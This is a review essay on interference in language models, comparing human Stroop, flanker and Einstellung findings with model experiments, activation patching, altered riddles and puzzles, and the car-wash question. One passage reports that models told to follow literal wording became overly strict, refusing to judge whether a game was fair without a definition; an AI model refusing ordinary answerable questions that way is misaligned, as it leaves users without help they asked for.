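Someone who names the ink colour correctly despite a conflicting word may have strengthened the response to the colour, suppressed the response to the word, or done both. The task-demand units in the 1990 network only strengthen the relevant pathway. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, a textbook chapter, likewise describes control as excitatory support for the weaker pathway. But Cohen and colleagues designed the network this way for simplicity. They wrote that they did not know whether attention mainly excites or inhibits, and suspected that it does both.

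Response times on a single item can't easily show whether the right response was strengthened or the wrong one suppressed. In the network, response time depends on how far one output leads the other, and that lead is the same whether the right output gains 0.1 or the wrong one loses 0.1. Researchers have instead looked for after-effects of suppression. If a person suppresses the response "green" to ignore the word "green", they should find "green" harder to say a moment later.

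In 1977 the psychologist Trammell Neill found that people were slower to name an ink colour if its name was the word they had just ignored, for instance when "green" in red ink came before "blue" in green ink. MacLeod reviews this work and favours the explanation that people suppress the ignored word, but the effect is fragile. It disappeared when Neill and a colleague told people to put speed before accuracy, and it faded when the gap between items grew from one second to two. When people pressed keys instead of speaking, the same sequence made them faster. David Lowe could remove or even reverse the effect by changing the mix of items, and he didn't think it required suppression. If people do suppress the ignored word, they seem to do so only under some conditions.

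In a language model, researchers can change the internal activations directly and watch the scores of both answers. Wang did this with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. The experiment used antonyms and five models with 1 to 2 billion weights. In the conflict prompt, a definition of "small" as "big" comes before a request for a synonym of "small". In the neutral prompt, a word such as "thing" replaces "small". Wang copied activations from the neutral run into the conflict run at three positions: the word being defined, the word given as its meaning ("big"), and the defined word when it reappears in the request.

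The measure was the share of the lost preference that came back. If $M$ is the target's score minus the distractor's score, recovery is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the neutral result. Patching all three positions gave average recoveries of 0.92 to 1.06 in the five models. At the same layer, the best pair of positions, which was always the two occurrences of the defined word, reached only 0.59 to 0.89.

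Part of this result is unsurprising because the two prompts differ only in the defined word, so overwriting both of its occurrences early in the network comes close to swapping one prompt for the other. The third position is more interesting because the token there is "big" in both prompts. Its activations differ only because "small" comes before it in one prompt and "thing" in the other.

Wang then kept the right activations for both occurrences of the defined word, but took those for the target from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and its average was below zero in every model, so this patch did more harm than good. The scores in Gemma-2-2B show why:

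| Patch | Change in target's score | Change in distractor's score | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three positions from the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Target position from another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

The second patch lowered the distractor's score more than the first did, but it left the model worse off because it lowered the target's score even more. The other four models also got worse in this way. Lowering the familiar answer's score is therefore not enough if the new answer's score falls further, and recording only the distractor's score would have made the second patch look better than the first.

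These results don't show that strengthening matters more than suppression. In the patch that worked, the target's score hardly rose in Gemma-2-2B and fell in the other four models, so the improvement came from a larger fall in the distractor's score. The raw scores are also hard to interpret individually, because subtracting the same amount from every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Only the gap between the two answers' scores has a clear meaning, much as in the 1990 network.

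The other item usually had a different target, too. Its activations might have carried "cold" into a prompt about "big", which would lower the score of "big" whether or not the model had linked "big" to the defined word. Wang notes that a fairer test would take activations from an item with the same target. Since prior strength did not predict interference among the antonyms, the patching can't explain why stronger associations interfered more in the other three types.

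## Stroop and flanker tests given to models

The redefinition experiments borrowed only the logic of the Stroop task. Other researchers have given models the laboratory tests themselves, with as few changes as possible. They show coloured words to models that accept images, much as they would to people, and give text-only models a written substitute. Like people, most of the models do worse when the word conflicts with the colour, but many lose far more accuracy than people do. Researchers disagree about whether this is a built-in limit of language models or a weakness that disappears with larger size and better training.

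### Long lists of coloured words

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of lists of up to 40 coloured words and asked them either to read the words or to name the ink colours. In some lists every word conflicted with its ink colour, in some every word matched, and some mixed the two. There were also two kinds of neutral list, one of office words and one of strings of Xs. The preprint was posted in March 2025, and PNAS Nexus published the paper in June 2026.

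When color words were printed in conflicting ink colors, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the inks correctly in lists of 5 words and 57 percent in lists of 10, according to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*. Its accuracy fell to 22 percent with 20 words and 15 percent with 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 percent with 20 words and 24 percent with 40. People stay at about 95 percent even in tests lasting up to an hour.

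According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy on matching lists stayed excellent as the lists grew. This is weak evidence that the models could cope with long lists, because a model can get every matching item right by reading the words. Strings of Xs are a better check, because naming the colours of 40 of them takes the same colour vision and place-keeping as naming the colours of 40 words. In *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Dolan (2026) quotes Patel as saying that accuracy on the strings of Xs was nearly perfect. If the models managed this at every length, problems with colour vision or place-keeping can't fully explain their errors on mismatched lists.

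Mixed lists were harder still, with accuracy on their conflicting items falling to nearly zero. (Dolan gives 1 percent for GPT-4o at 20 and 40 words and 10 percent for Claude at 40. The article assigns these figures to the fully conflicting lists, but they fit the mixed ones better.) One possible reason is that a model's own answers become part of the text it continues. After it mistakenly reads a few words, its answers resemble those of a model that was asked to read, which may encourage more reading. In a mixed list, the answers to matching items fit either task, so they indicate less clearly which task the model was given. If this is right, errors should cluster after the first mistake, but overall percentages can't show whether they do.

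In January 2025, Patel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, with no instructions. The model identified the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but still got three of the ten colours wrong.

In a smaller check in September 2025, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better than the older models. GPT-5 in its thinking mode could write and run a program that did the task perfectly, but the paper does not count that as passing.

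### One word at a time

Models do much better when each image contains a single item. In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 108 models on 84 Stroop images and on two flanker tasks of 180 images each, one with letters and one with digits. Every question offered two answers, so guessing would give 50 percent. A score well below that means the model is systematically choosing the distractor.

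Most models with roughly 3 to 30 billion weights were nearly perfect on congruent items and below chance on incongruent ones. The largest models, with around 100 billion weights, were nearly perfect on both. GPT-4o also resolved the conflict between a single word and its ink color, although it failed on most of the words in Patel and colleagues' longer lists.

Luo and colleagues also used harder "squared" tasks, in which the answer options contain conflicts too. In the Stroop version, the model sees a coloured word and must pick the option that names its ink colour, but the options are also printed in colours that may mislead it. Small models scored around chance. Large models did fairly well when all the cues agreed but fell below chance when they all conflicted, and no model came close to a perfect score in both cases.

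People show a similar dip when they have to answer almost immediately, and they recover with a few hundred milliseconds more. Luo and colleagues therefore treat model size as analogous to human processing time. The analogy is loose, because extra time lets the same brain work longer on the item, whereas a larger model is a different model, usually with different training.

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the group's revised paper, extends the tests to 4,410 questions and 47 models. It adds photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Average accuracy fell from 85.2 percent on congruent items to 56.7 percent on incongruent ones, and from 63.4 to 29.7 percent in the squared tasks. With the labelled photographs, 35 of the 47 models were clearly better at reading the label than at naming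 the object. But with coloured words, 37 of the 43 models compared read the word and named the colour about equally well. That is odd if a strong reading habit causes the interference, since people find reading the word much easier than naming the colour.

In some models, the imbalance may begin before the input reaches the language model. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. On 90 images of colour words in ink of a different colour, CLIP chose the right caption for the word 97.8 percent of the time and for the ink 20 percent of the time. With scrambled words such as "GRIV", it chose the right caption for the ink about 78 percent of the time.

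Teker and colleagues then looked for the pattern of numbers that represents each word and each ink colour inside CLIP. The word patterns were about twice as strong (an average length of 6.36 against 2.99), and the ink patterns were hard to tell apart. Replacing one word's pattern with another's always changed which caption fitted better, but replacing an ink's pattern did so only 37 percent of the time. This imbalance resembles the unequal pathways of the 1990 network. Some chat models, including LLaVA, receive images through an encoder like CLIP, so the language model may get only a weak signal of the ink colour when a readable word is present. If so, a wrong answer would be closer to a misperception of the ink than to a default answer overriding it.

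### Written versions of the tasks

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models with downloadable weights written versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published data from people. In their Stroop task, a written colour label replaces the ink, and the model must give the label and ignore the word. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6 percent on congruent items to 55.5 percent on incongruent ones. The accuracy of about 520 people who had done the task with real colours fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent.

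The models answered incongruent items with the word itself 37.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for people. These answers made up about 84 percent of the models' errors on incongruent items and 56 percent of people's. The table also shows results for the nine models with at least 27 billion weights.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors with conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 9.4 points |
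| Flanker: extra errors with conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.9 points |
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

The Stroop gap nearly disappeared in the large models, and only three of the nine had more interference than people. But nine models is a small sample, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between model size and interference across the whole set.

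The flanker average is misleadingly low because a model that guesses on both congruent and incongruent rows shows no interference. Only 18 of the 54 models beat chance on congruent rows, where every arrow points the same way. Among those 18, conflict added 32 percentage points more errors than it did in people.

In the go/no-go task, the model responds to one colour and withholds its response to any other. None of the nine largest models ever responded when it shouldn't have. People find withholding a response hard partly because they have to respond quickly. A model reading text has no such time pressure, so the perfect score doesn't show that it is better than people at withholding a response.

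*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights on a letter version of the flanker task. The models got only 40 to 60 percent of incongruent items right, while people get 93 to 96 percent. Even when the models were right, they gave the correct answer a lower probability on incongruent items than on congruent ones. Thinking helped a great deal, raising one model with 8 billion weights from 47 to 91 percent.

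Limited memory doesn't explain these results. The same six models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. In people, a larger working memory tends to go with better control of attention, but de Langis and colleagues found no such link in the models.

The models also did badly on a card-sorting task, in which the participant works out from feedback whether to sort by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. They sorted 12 to 52 percent of the cards correctly, compared with 77 percent for healthy adults. Psychologists often use this task to test whether people can drop an old rule, but the models sorted by the previous rule on at most 10 percent of cards, compared with 12 percent for people, and most of their errors did not follow that rule. Their low scores are therefore poor evidence of a prepotent response that they couldn't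 suppress.

Newer commercial models had little trouble with a different kind of conflict. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much harder it is for people to sort words when the categories are paired against a stereotype. For each word, the model chose between two pairs of labels. The congruent pairs were "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and the incongruent pairs swapped the genders.

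Swapping the pairings of gender with career and family lowered accuracy by an estimated 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 in GPT-5, the last too small to distinguish from zero. When science and arts replaced career and family, the drops were 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points. The task may be easy for a model because it can match a career word to "Career" and ignore gender. Cohen and Kincaid also suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may have weakened these associations. The near-zero result for GPT-5 therefore doesn't contradict its poor performance on long lists of coloured words.

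### Confidence reports

If a model's confidence fell when two answers competed, users could take a low rating as a warning. Hou and colleagues tested how well confidence tracks correctness in general, using two-choice questions in French. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.714 and the models 0.573. The models were also overconfident. Their ratings averaged 86 percent, but they answered 66 percent of the questions correctly.

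The probabilities behind the models' answers were a better guide to which answers were likely to be right than the ratings the models stated. In the 41 models where Hou and colleagues could make a good comparison, the probabilities scored 0.763 and the stated ratings 0.569. The models' calculations evidently contained this information, but their written ratings reflected little of it.

Betting worked no better than rating. In a task where models classified strings of letters and then placed a high or low bet on each answer, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Gemma3 27B classified 86.7 percent of the strings correctly and bet low every time. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and switched which letter meant the high bet, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, so they seem to have chosen by letter rather than by the size of the bet.

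None of this involved Stroop or flanker items, so it doesn't show that the probabilities would reveal an override. But de Langis and colleagues found lower probabilities on incongruent flanker items, which suggests that the probabilities might reveal conflict, at least when the model answers correctly.

### Did the models understand the task?

A person who misunderstands a Stroop test can ask the experimenter, and practice items usually expose the mistake, but a model just answers. Hou and colleagues cite research by Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis, who found that misunderstanding can explain models' failures on the n-back task, where participants say whether the current letter matches the one n places earlier. Hou and colleagues' own results look similar. In the two-back version, models reported a match for 33 percent of ordinary letters that did not match, compared with 7 percent for people.

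The wording of the question can greatly change a Stroop result. Teker and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the ink colour of conflicting words. It answered correctly 60 percent of the time with a short, direct question, but only 31 percent with a longer one that included an instruction to ignore the written word. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent. They asked some of the other models "What color is the word in this image?", which could reasonably be read as a question about the colour that the word names.

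This means we can't measure a model's interference using only one wording of the instruction. It doesn't prove that the low scores come from misunderstanding, because if a model already understands the task, a clearer instruction might act like a stronger task-demand signal in the 1990 network.

Written labels cause a different problem. In Hou and colleagues' version, the colour is also given as a word, so the model has to read both words and report the right one. The high error rate looks more like a failure to select the right part of the prompt, which isn't quite what Stroop measured. It can't come from reading being easier than colour naming, because the model has to read both.

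In a written flanker task, the model also has to identify which of several letters is the middle one, whereas people know where to look. In one of de Langis and colleagues' examples, a thinking model's output expressed uncertainty about whether the "middle letter" was the exact centre of the row. Congruent rows can't reveal this difficulty, because every letter calls for the same response. Rows whose outer letters have no assigned response would reveal it, because a model that couldn't find the middle would fail on those as well.

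Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the results of Luo and colleagues' image tests. In separate checks without a conflict, the models correctly recognised colours, words and central characters 85 percent of the time overall, but many still chose the distractor when there was a conflict.

### Does the architecture lack executive control?

Patel and colleagues blame the *transformer*, the design used in nearly all current language models, which is built around attention heads. Psychologists divide human attention into staying alert, directing attention to something, and *executive control*, which gives priority to the current goal when responses compete. Patel and colleagues argue that transformers have no explicit mechanism for executive control. An instruction can reduce the influence of the written words but can't block it, and nothing strengthens the instruction when more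 conflicting words appear. On this view, models succeed on short lists and fail on long ones because interference grows while control stays the same.

Wang, Li and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that ordinary training can produce control if the model is big enough. Large transformers resolve the conflict in single images without the built-in task-demand units that the 1990 network needed. But even the largest models in their tests failed the harder tasks. The researchers also suggest that making models as good at recognising objects as at reading text will require changes to architecture or training, not just greater size.

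Patel's distinction between weakening a response and blocking it is less decisive than it sounds, because an imperfect control signal can still be strong enough to produce the right answer nearly every time. The task-demand units in the 1990 network didn't block the word either. We still need to explain why the signal works for five words but fails for 40.

An obvious objection is that the models tested are old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already old when the paper appeared, and the check on their successors is now more than a year old. None of these studies tested a model released in autumn 2026, and Teker and colleagues, whose paper dates from October 2026, used older open models. A claim about an architecture has to hold for its best examples, so a single transformer that could reliably name the ink colors of 40 conflicting color words, without running code, would refute the strong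 version of the claim.

In the interview with Dolan, Patel accepts that models could learn to handle longer lists with more training data. But he expects them to learn a trick specific to the task, not the general control that people can apply to a conflict they have never practised. He also rules out letting models run code or write out their reasoning, which he compares to blurring one's vision to avoid reading the words. This seems fair for code, which removes the conflict, but more debatable for reasoning, since people may also keep to a rule by repeating it to themselves.

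If more training can fix the problem, the architecture doesn't forbid the behaviour, and the disagreement is about whether the learned control generalises. To test that, researchers could train small transformers on short lists of conflicting colour words, then test them on much longer lists and on a conflict they hadn't been trained on, such as a flanker task. Success on both would count heavily against Patel's view. If the models improved only on the kind of list they had practised, however much training they received, his view would look much stronger, especially if a model with an added control component succeeded after the same training. Gong and Zhang have already used small models in this way in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, training transformers on the n-back task to find out whether the attention mechanism limits their working memory.

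A cheaper experiment would give the same model 40 conflicting words in one image, in 40 separate prompts, and in 40 successive images within one conversation. Failure only with the single image would point to the difficulty of handling a crowded picture. Failure in the conversation as well would suggest that the instruction loses influence as other text accumulates, or that earlier mistakes encourage later ones. (The images in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) contain just two words, but its purpose is to see whether conflict on one affects the other.)

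A Simon task would help too, but none of these studies includes one, and Luo and colleagues leave stimulus-response conflicts to future work. A model has no hands, so the experimenter might put the two answer options on the left and right of an image and place the stimulus nearer the wrong one. The misleading feature would then be a position instead of a word. Models that did as badly on this test as on the Stroop task would seem to have a general problem with conflict, whereas models that passed it might only have trouble ignoring text.

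## Familiar puzzles with a fact changed

In the Stroop and flanker tasks, a misleading word or symbol triggers a single wrong response. A familiar puzzle can bring to mind a whole method of solving it. In people, a method can become the default after a few minutes of practice.

### Luchins's water jars

In experiments published in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In one problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems that this method solves, Luchins gave people jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a goal of 18. The practised method still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but it is much easier to fill A and C (15 + 3 = 18). Most people who had practised used the long method,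 while almost everyone who had not used the short one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, after a German word for attitude.

The long method wasted effort here but gave the right answer, whereas on other problems it fails. *Mind the Trap*, a later study that adapted Luchins's task, includes a problem with jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a goal of 6. The practised method leaves 9 units, but the right solution is 14 − 8. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) write that many people who have practised the method call such a problem unsolvable, although people who haven't can solve it quickly. Those who have practised notice that the usual method fails and don't give its answer, so this is not quite an override, but the familiar method still keeps them from finding another.

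Ellis and Reingold also describe an experiment in which expert chess players found a familiar five-move checkmate and then looked for a shorter one. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but they still looked more often at the parts of the board involved in the familiar checkmate.

A warning helps some people. When Luchins told participants "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Pressure strengthens the effect. When Luchins gave 98 schoolchildren a timed test and told them it would affect their grades, 97 percent failed a problem that the practised method couldn't solve, compared with 58 percent in a version without the pressure. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) found that more practice also led to worse results on the water-jar task.

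Luchins's participants learned the method during the experiment, so the closest equivalent for a language model would be practice problems in the prompt. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested this on three older models using addition problems. The practice did not change how many steps the models took, but six problems per condition are too few to show much. Most researchers instead use puzzles that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

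### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it no longer needed a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

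Nine models answered every item ten times, each time in a fresh prompt, and gave a one-sentence explanation. A hundred people each wrote answers to three riddles and three altered riddles, with no time limit.

| Measure | Riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: right answers | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: right answers | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: used a trick interpretation | 82.7% | 49.7% |
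| People: used a trick interpretation | 63.3% | 11.6% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8 percent of their errors on these riddles involved a trick interpretation. This category includes the riddle's stock solution, but a new and equally far-fetched explanation would also count.

Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per item but found that some items had other reasonable answers. For instance, the cowboy in the original riddle could have arrived at midnight as Sunday began and left later that morning. The figures above include such answers as correct, and stricter marking gave the same pattern. Some of the altered riddles are still strange questions. One asks "What am I?" about something that has keys and can open locks, and the expected answer is a locksmith or anyone else with keys. A cleverer answer from a model would be understandable, but people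 mostly answered the same questions plainly.

Fascendini and colleagues measured how well the models knew the riddles by giving them the first 40 percent of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. When recall was one standard deviation more accurate, the odds of solving the riddle were 1.43 times as high, and the odds of solving its altered version were 0.76 times as high. The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. For a model with a 50 percent chance on both versions, that improvement in recall would mean a 59 percent chance on the riddle and a 43 percent chance on the altered one.

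We would expect this if interference grows with prior strength, although it is only a correlation. Knowing a riddle well doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word, more than any other model, but Claude got 35 percent of the altered riddles right, while Gemini got 86 percent. The study doesn't explain the difference. None of the nine models used thinking before answering, so the results may not hold for models that do.

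### How often is the wrong answer the stock solution?

Researchers have run similar tests with logic and maths puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variations on 25 well-known puzzles. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built RoR-Bench by changing a key condition in each of 158 Chinese puzzles, mostly at primary-school level. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* pairs 97 puzzles with "unpuzzles", versions made trivially easy by small edits.

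| Test | Best score on altered items | Same model on originals | Wrong answers that repeat the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascendini and colleagues | 86% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 96% | Not reported |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 60% (o3) | Nearly perfect | Not reported |
| Yan and colleagues | 30% (o1) | 86% | Not reported |
| *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle* | 74% (o3) | 88% | 28–60%, depending on the model |

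The scores aren't directly comparable because the models and puzzles differ too much. The last three tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The final column matters most here because only the kind of error it shows can be an override.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that stock solutions dominate the errors and that the models do worse than people, but they give no figure for the first claim and no human score for the second. Their examples show convincingly where the wrong answers come from, but it is less clear that the official answers are right. In one, a condemned man must choose between a room with a "fireplace of raging fires", a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the third room, saying the lions would be dead or too weak to attack. That makes sense in the usual riddle, where the lions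 have gone three years without food. The official answer here is the first room, apparently because the fires are in a fireplace, but many people would dispute that.

In one of Yan and colleagues' puzzles, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at 60 and 70 km/h. In the original, they drive towards each other and meet after 300 ÷ 130, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong in both Chinese and an English translation. The English error is weak evidence because the translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which could also describe cars driving towards each other.

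The unpuzzles provide the best evidence about the errors, because four people read the solutions and looked for material from the original puzzles. Across the eight models they examined, about 45 percent of the wrong answers had a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. Another 37 percent contained something else from the original, such as an assumption that no longer applied. About 18 percent had nothing carried over.

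Some correct answers also showed traces of it. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The easy version has 15 purple and 15 yellow, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible. But like Luchins's participants, it used a long method where a short one would do, reusing the algebra of the original proof and never mentioning the pairing.

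### The same puzzle in different words

To check whether the models could solve the altered puzzles at all, the researchers made a third version of 64 unpuzzles, with the same logic but a new setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. These versions are roughly neutral items because they don't use the familiar wording.

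All nine models tested did better on the reworded puzzles than on the unpuzzles, by 5 percentage points for o3, 19 for GPT-4o and 11 on average. The familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors. But the models still got 20 to 52 percent of the reworded puzzles wrong, so many of the errors on the unpuzzles may have other causes.

The interference also looks smaller when the unpuzzles are compared with the reworded puzzles than when they are compared with the originals. On the same 64 puzzles, accuracy was 16 points lower on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Part of that gap is probably facilitation, since memory helps on the originals. RoR-Bench has no reworded versions, so we can't tell how much of its average drop of 52 points is interference.

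### A reversed Monty Hall problem

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, changed the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, so that its answer is reversed. In the usual version, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, which hides the car two times out of three.

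In the altered version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep more than the car. The host can't tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both remaining doors hide sheep. The host reveals the ordinary sheep, which is not the one the contestant wants. Each row of the table starts with a probability of 1/3.

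| Behind the contestant's door | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| The special sheep | 1 | 1/3 |
| The car | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The ordinary sheep | 0 | 0 |

The first row is twice as likely as the second, so the contestant already has the special sheep two times out of three and should stay. Several models answered "switch". Avena and colleagues tested 16 models and settings but don't say how many gave this answer. The result is weaker evidence of an override than the cowboy riddle, because the right answer takes some calculation and a model could answer "switch" by miscalculating.

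Avena and colleagues also rewrote classic probability problems with new stories but the same mathematics. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average, even though some models recognised the original problems. Familiar wording evidently helps models when the usual answer is still right, so relying on it is a good strategy most of the time.

### Is the familiar answer a reasonable guess?

Nearly every text that looks like the cowboy riddle has a trick answer, so it is reasonable for a model trained on such texts to predict one. On this view, the error is a sensible inference that happens to be wrong. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whether we call it pattern matching or rational inference, the models don't evaluate the content of the question to see whether a trick is needed.

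That reply is too strong, because the content did affect the models' answers. They used a trick interpretation on 83 percent of the riddles but only 50 percent of the altered ones. A rational reader would also take the content into account, so the question is whether it affected the models' answers enough.

Whether a reader should take "Monday" as a mistake depends on how often people who write "Monday" mean "Sunday", not on how popular the original riddle is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people type out the riddle and 100 of them change the day to "Monday" on purpose. If another 1,000 type "Monday" by mistake, the odds are ten to one that someone who wrote "Monday" meant the original. If only 10 do so by mistake, the odds are ten to one that the change was deliberate.

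The objection therefore holds when a slip is more likely than a deliberate change. One of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles may be such a case. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and in the usual version each picks a direction at random, which gives a 3/4 chance of a collision. In the altered version, all three "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. The phrase is odd enough to look like a mistake, and one model explicitly reinterpreted it as picking a direction at random. Even then, a good answer would mention the literal reading too.

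The objection is much weaker when the change is hard to make by accident. In another of Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. The altered version ties the rope to a post and puts the food 3 metres away. Someone is unlikely to add the post by mistake, and it rules out the usual answer.

Yan and colleagues tested the typing-error explanation by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised scores on the altered puzzles by only 5 points on average, and by 11 points for o1, the best model. But it also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 82 to 44 percent. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to judge whether a game was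 fair without a definition of fairness.

They also tried putting solved examples in the prompt, and report the effects for nine models in detail:

| Added to the prompt | Average gain on altered puzzles |
|---|---|
| One other altered puzzle, with its solution | 4 points |
| Five other altered puzzles, with solutions | 10 points |
| The original version of the same puzzle, with its solution | 5 points |
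| The original version and the guarantee | 13 points |

These results are hard to explain as rational inference. Someone who has just seen five altered puzzles with their solutions should expect the sixth to be altered too, yet the models improved only a little. The highest score with any of these additions was 49 percent, for o1, compared with 86 percent on the original puzzles.

The expectation that a puzzle has a solution seemed to matter a great deal for some models on the 32 altered puzzles that have none. GPT-4.5 identified only 13 percent of these as unsolvable at first, but 58 percent after it received the guarantee and one example of an unsolvable puzzle. DeepSeek-R1's share rose only from 3 to 11 percent. Treating a question as answerable can be a reasonable default, but DeepSeek-R1 mostly still did so after the prompt had given it a reason not to.

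The link between recall and failure in the riddle study fits both explanations. Someone who knows a riddle by heart will find its usual answer harder to ignore, and also has more reason to think that a different version is a misquotation.

### People have a different default

People in the riddle study took questions literally by default, so the original riddles were the incongruent items for them and the altered ones were congruent. The reverse was true for the models. People scored 30 points lower on incongruent items than on congruent ones, and models scored 34 points lower, a much smaller difference between the two groups than the raw scores suggest.

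People scored 80.5 percent on the altered riddles, but this is poor evidence that they suppress defaults better than the models do, because their own default gave the right answer. Better evidence is that their use of trick interpretations differed by 52 points between the two kinds of riddle, compared with 33 points for the models.

However, interference does not explain all of the 30-point drop in people, because someone who looks for a riddle's trick may still not find it. Literal readings accounted for 57.6 percent of people's errors on the riddles, while trick readings accounted for 90.8 percent of the models' errors on the altered riddles. People also saw both kinds of item in one session, so they could learn that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each item alone.

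The biggest difference is that most of the people apparently didn't know the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight of the 600 human answers because the participant had seen the riddle before, but they kept the answers of models that could recite it. The study therefore compares models that had often memorised an answer with people who had none to suppress. A fairer test would have people learn the riddles by heart before seeing the altered versions. Luchins's results suggest that many of them would then look for tricks that aren't there.

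## Hidden constraints and the need for paired questions

In the altered riddles, the prompt stated the fact that ruled out the familiar answer. But people often leave such facts out because they expect everyone to know them. A model then has to infer the fact before it can use it. If it gives the familiar answer, it is harder for researchers to tell whether the default overrode the fact or the model never noticed the fact.

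### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four AI assistants that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) recommended walking.

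In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the same question, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 chose walking. Over ten runs each, 5 models always chose driving, 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers. A survey company also asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5 percent chose driving. Only seven models did better. Some people who chose walking may have clicked carelessly, but the survey didn't ask for reasons.

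Most of the wrong answers discussed the short distance and never mentioned that the car had to be there. A few came closer to an override. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then chose walking. In Jo's experiments with the same model, about a tenth of the failed answers mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

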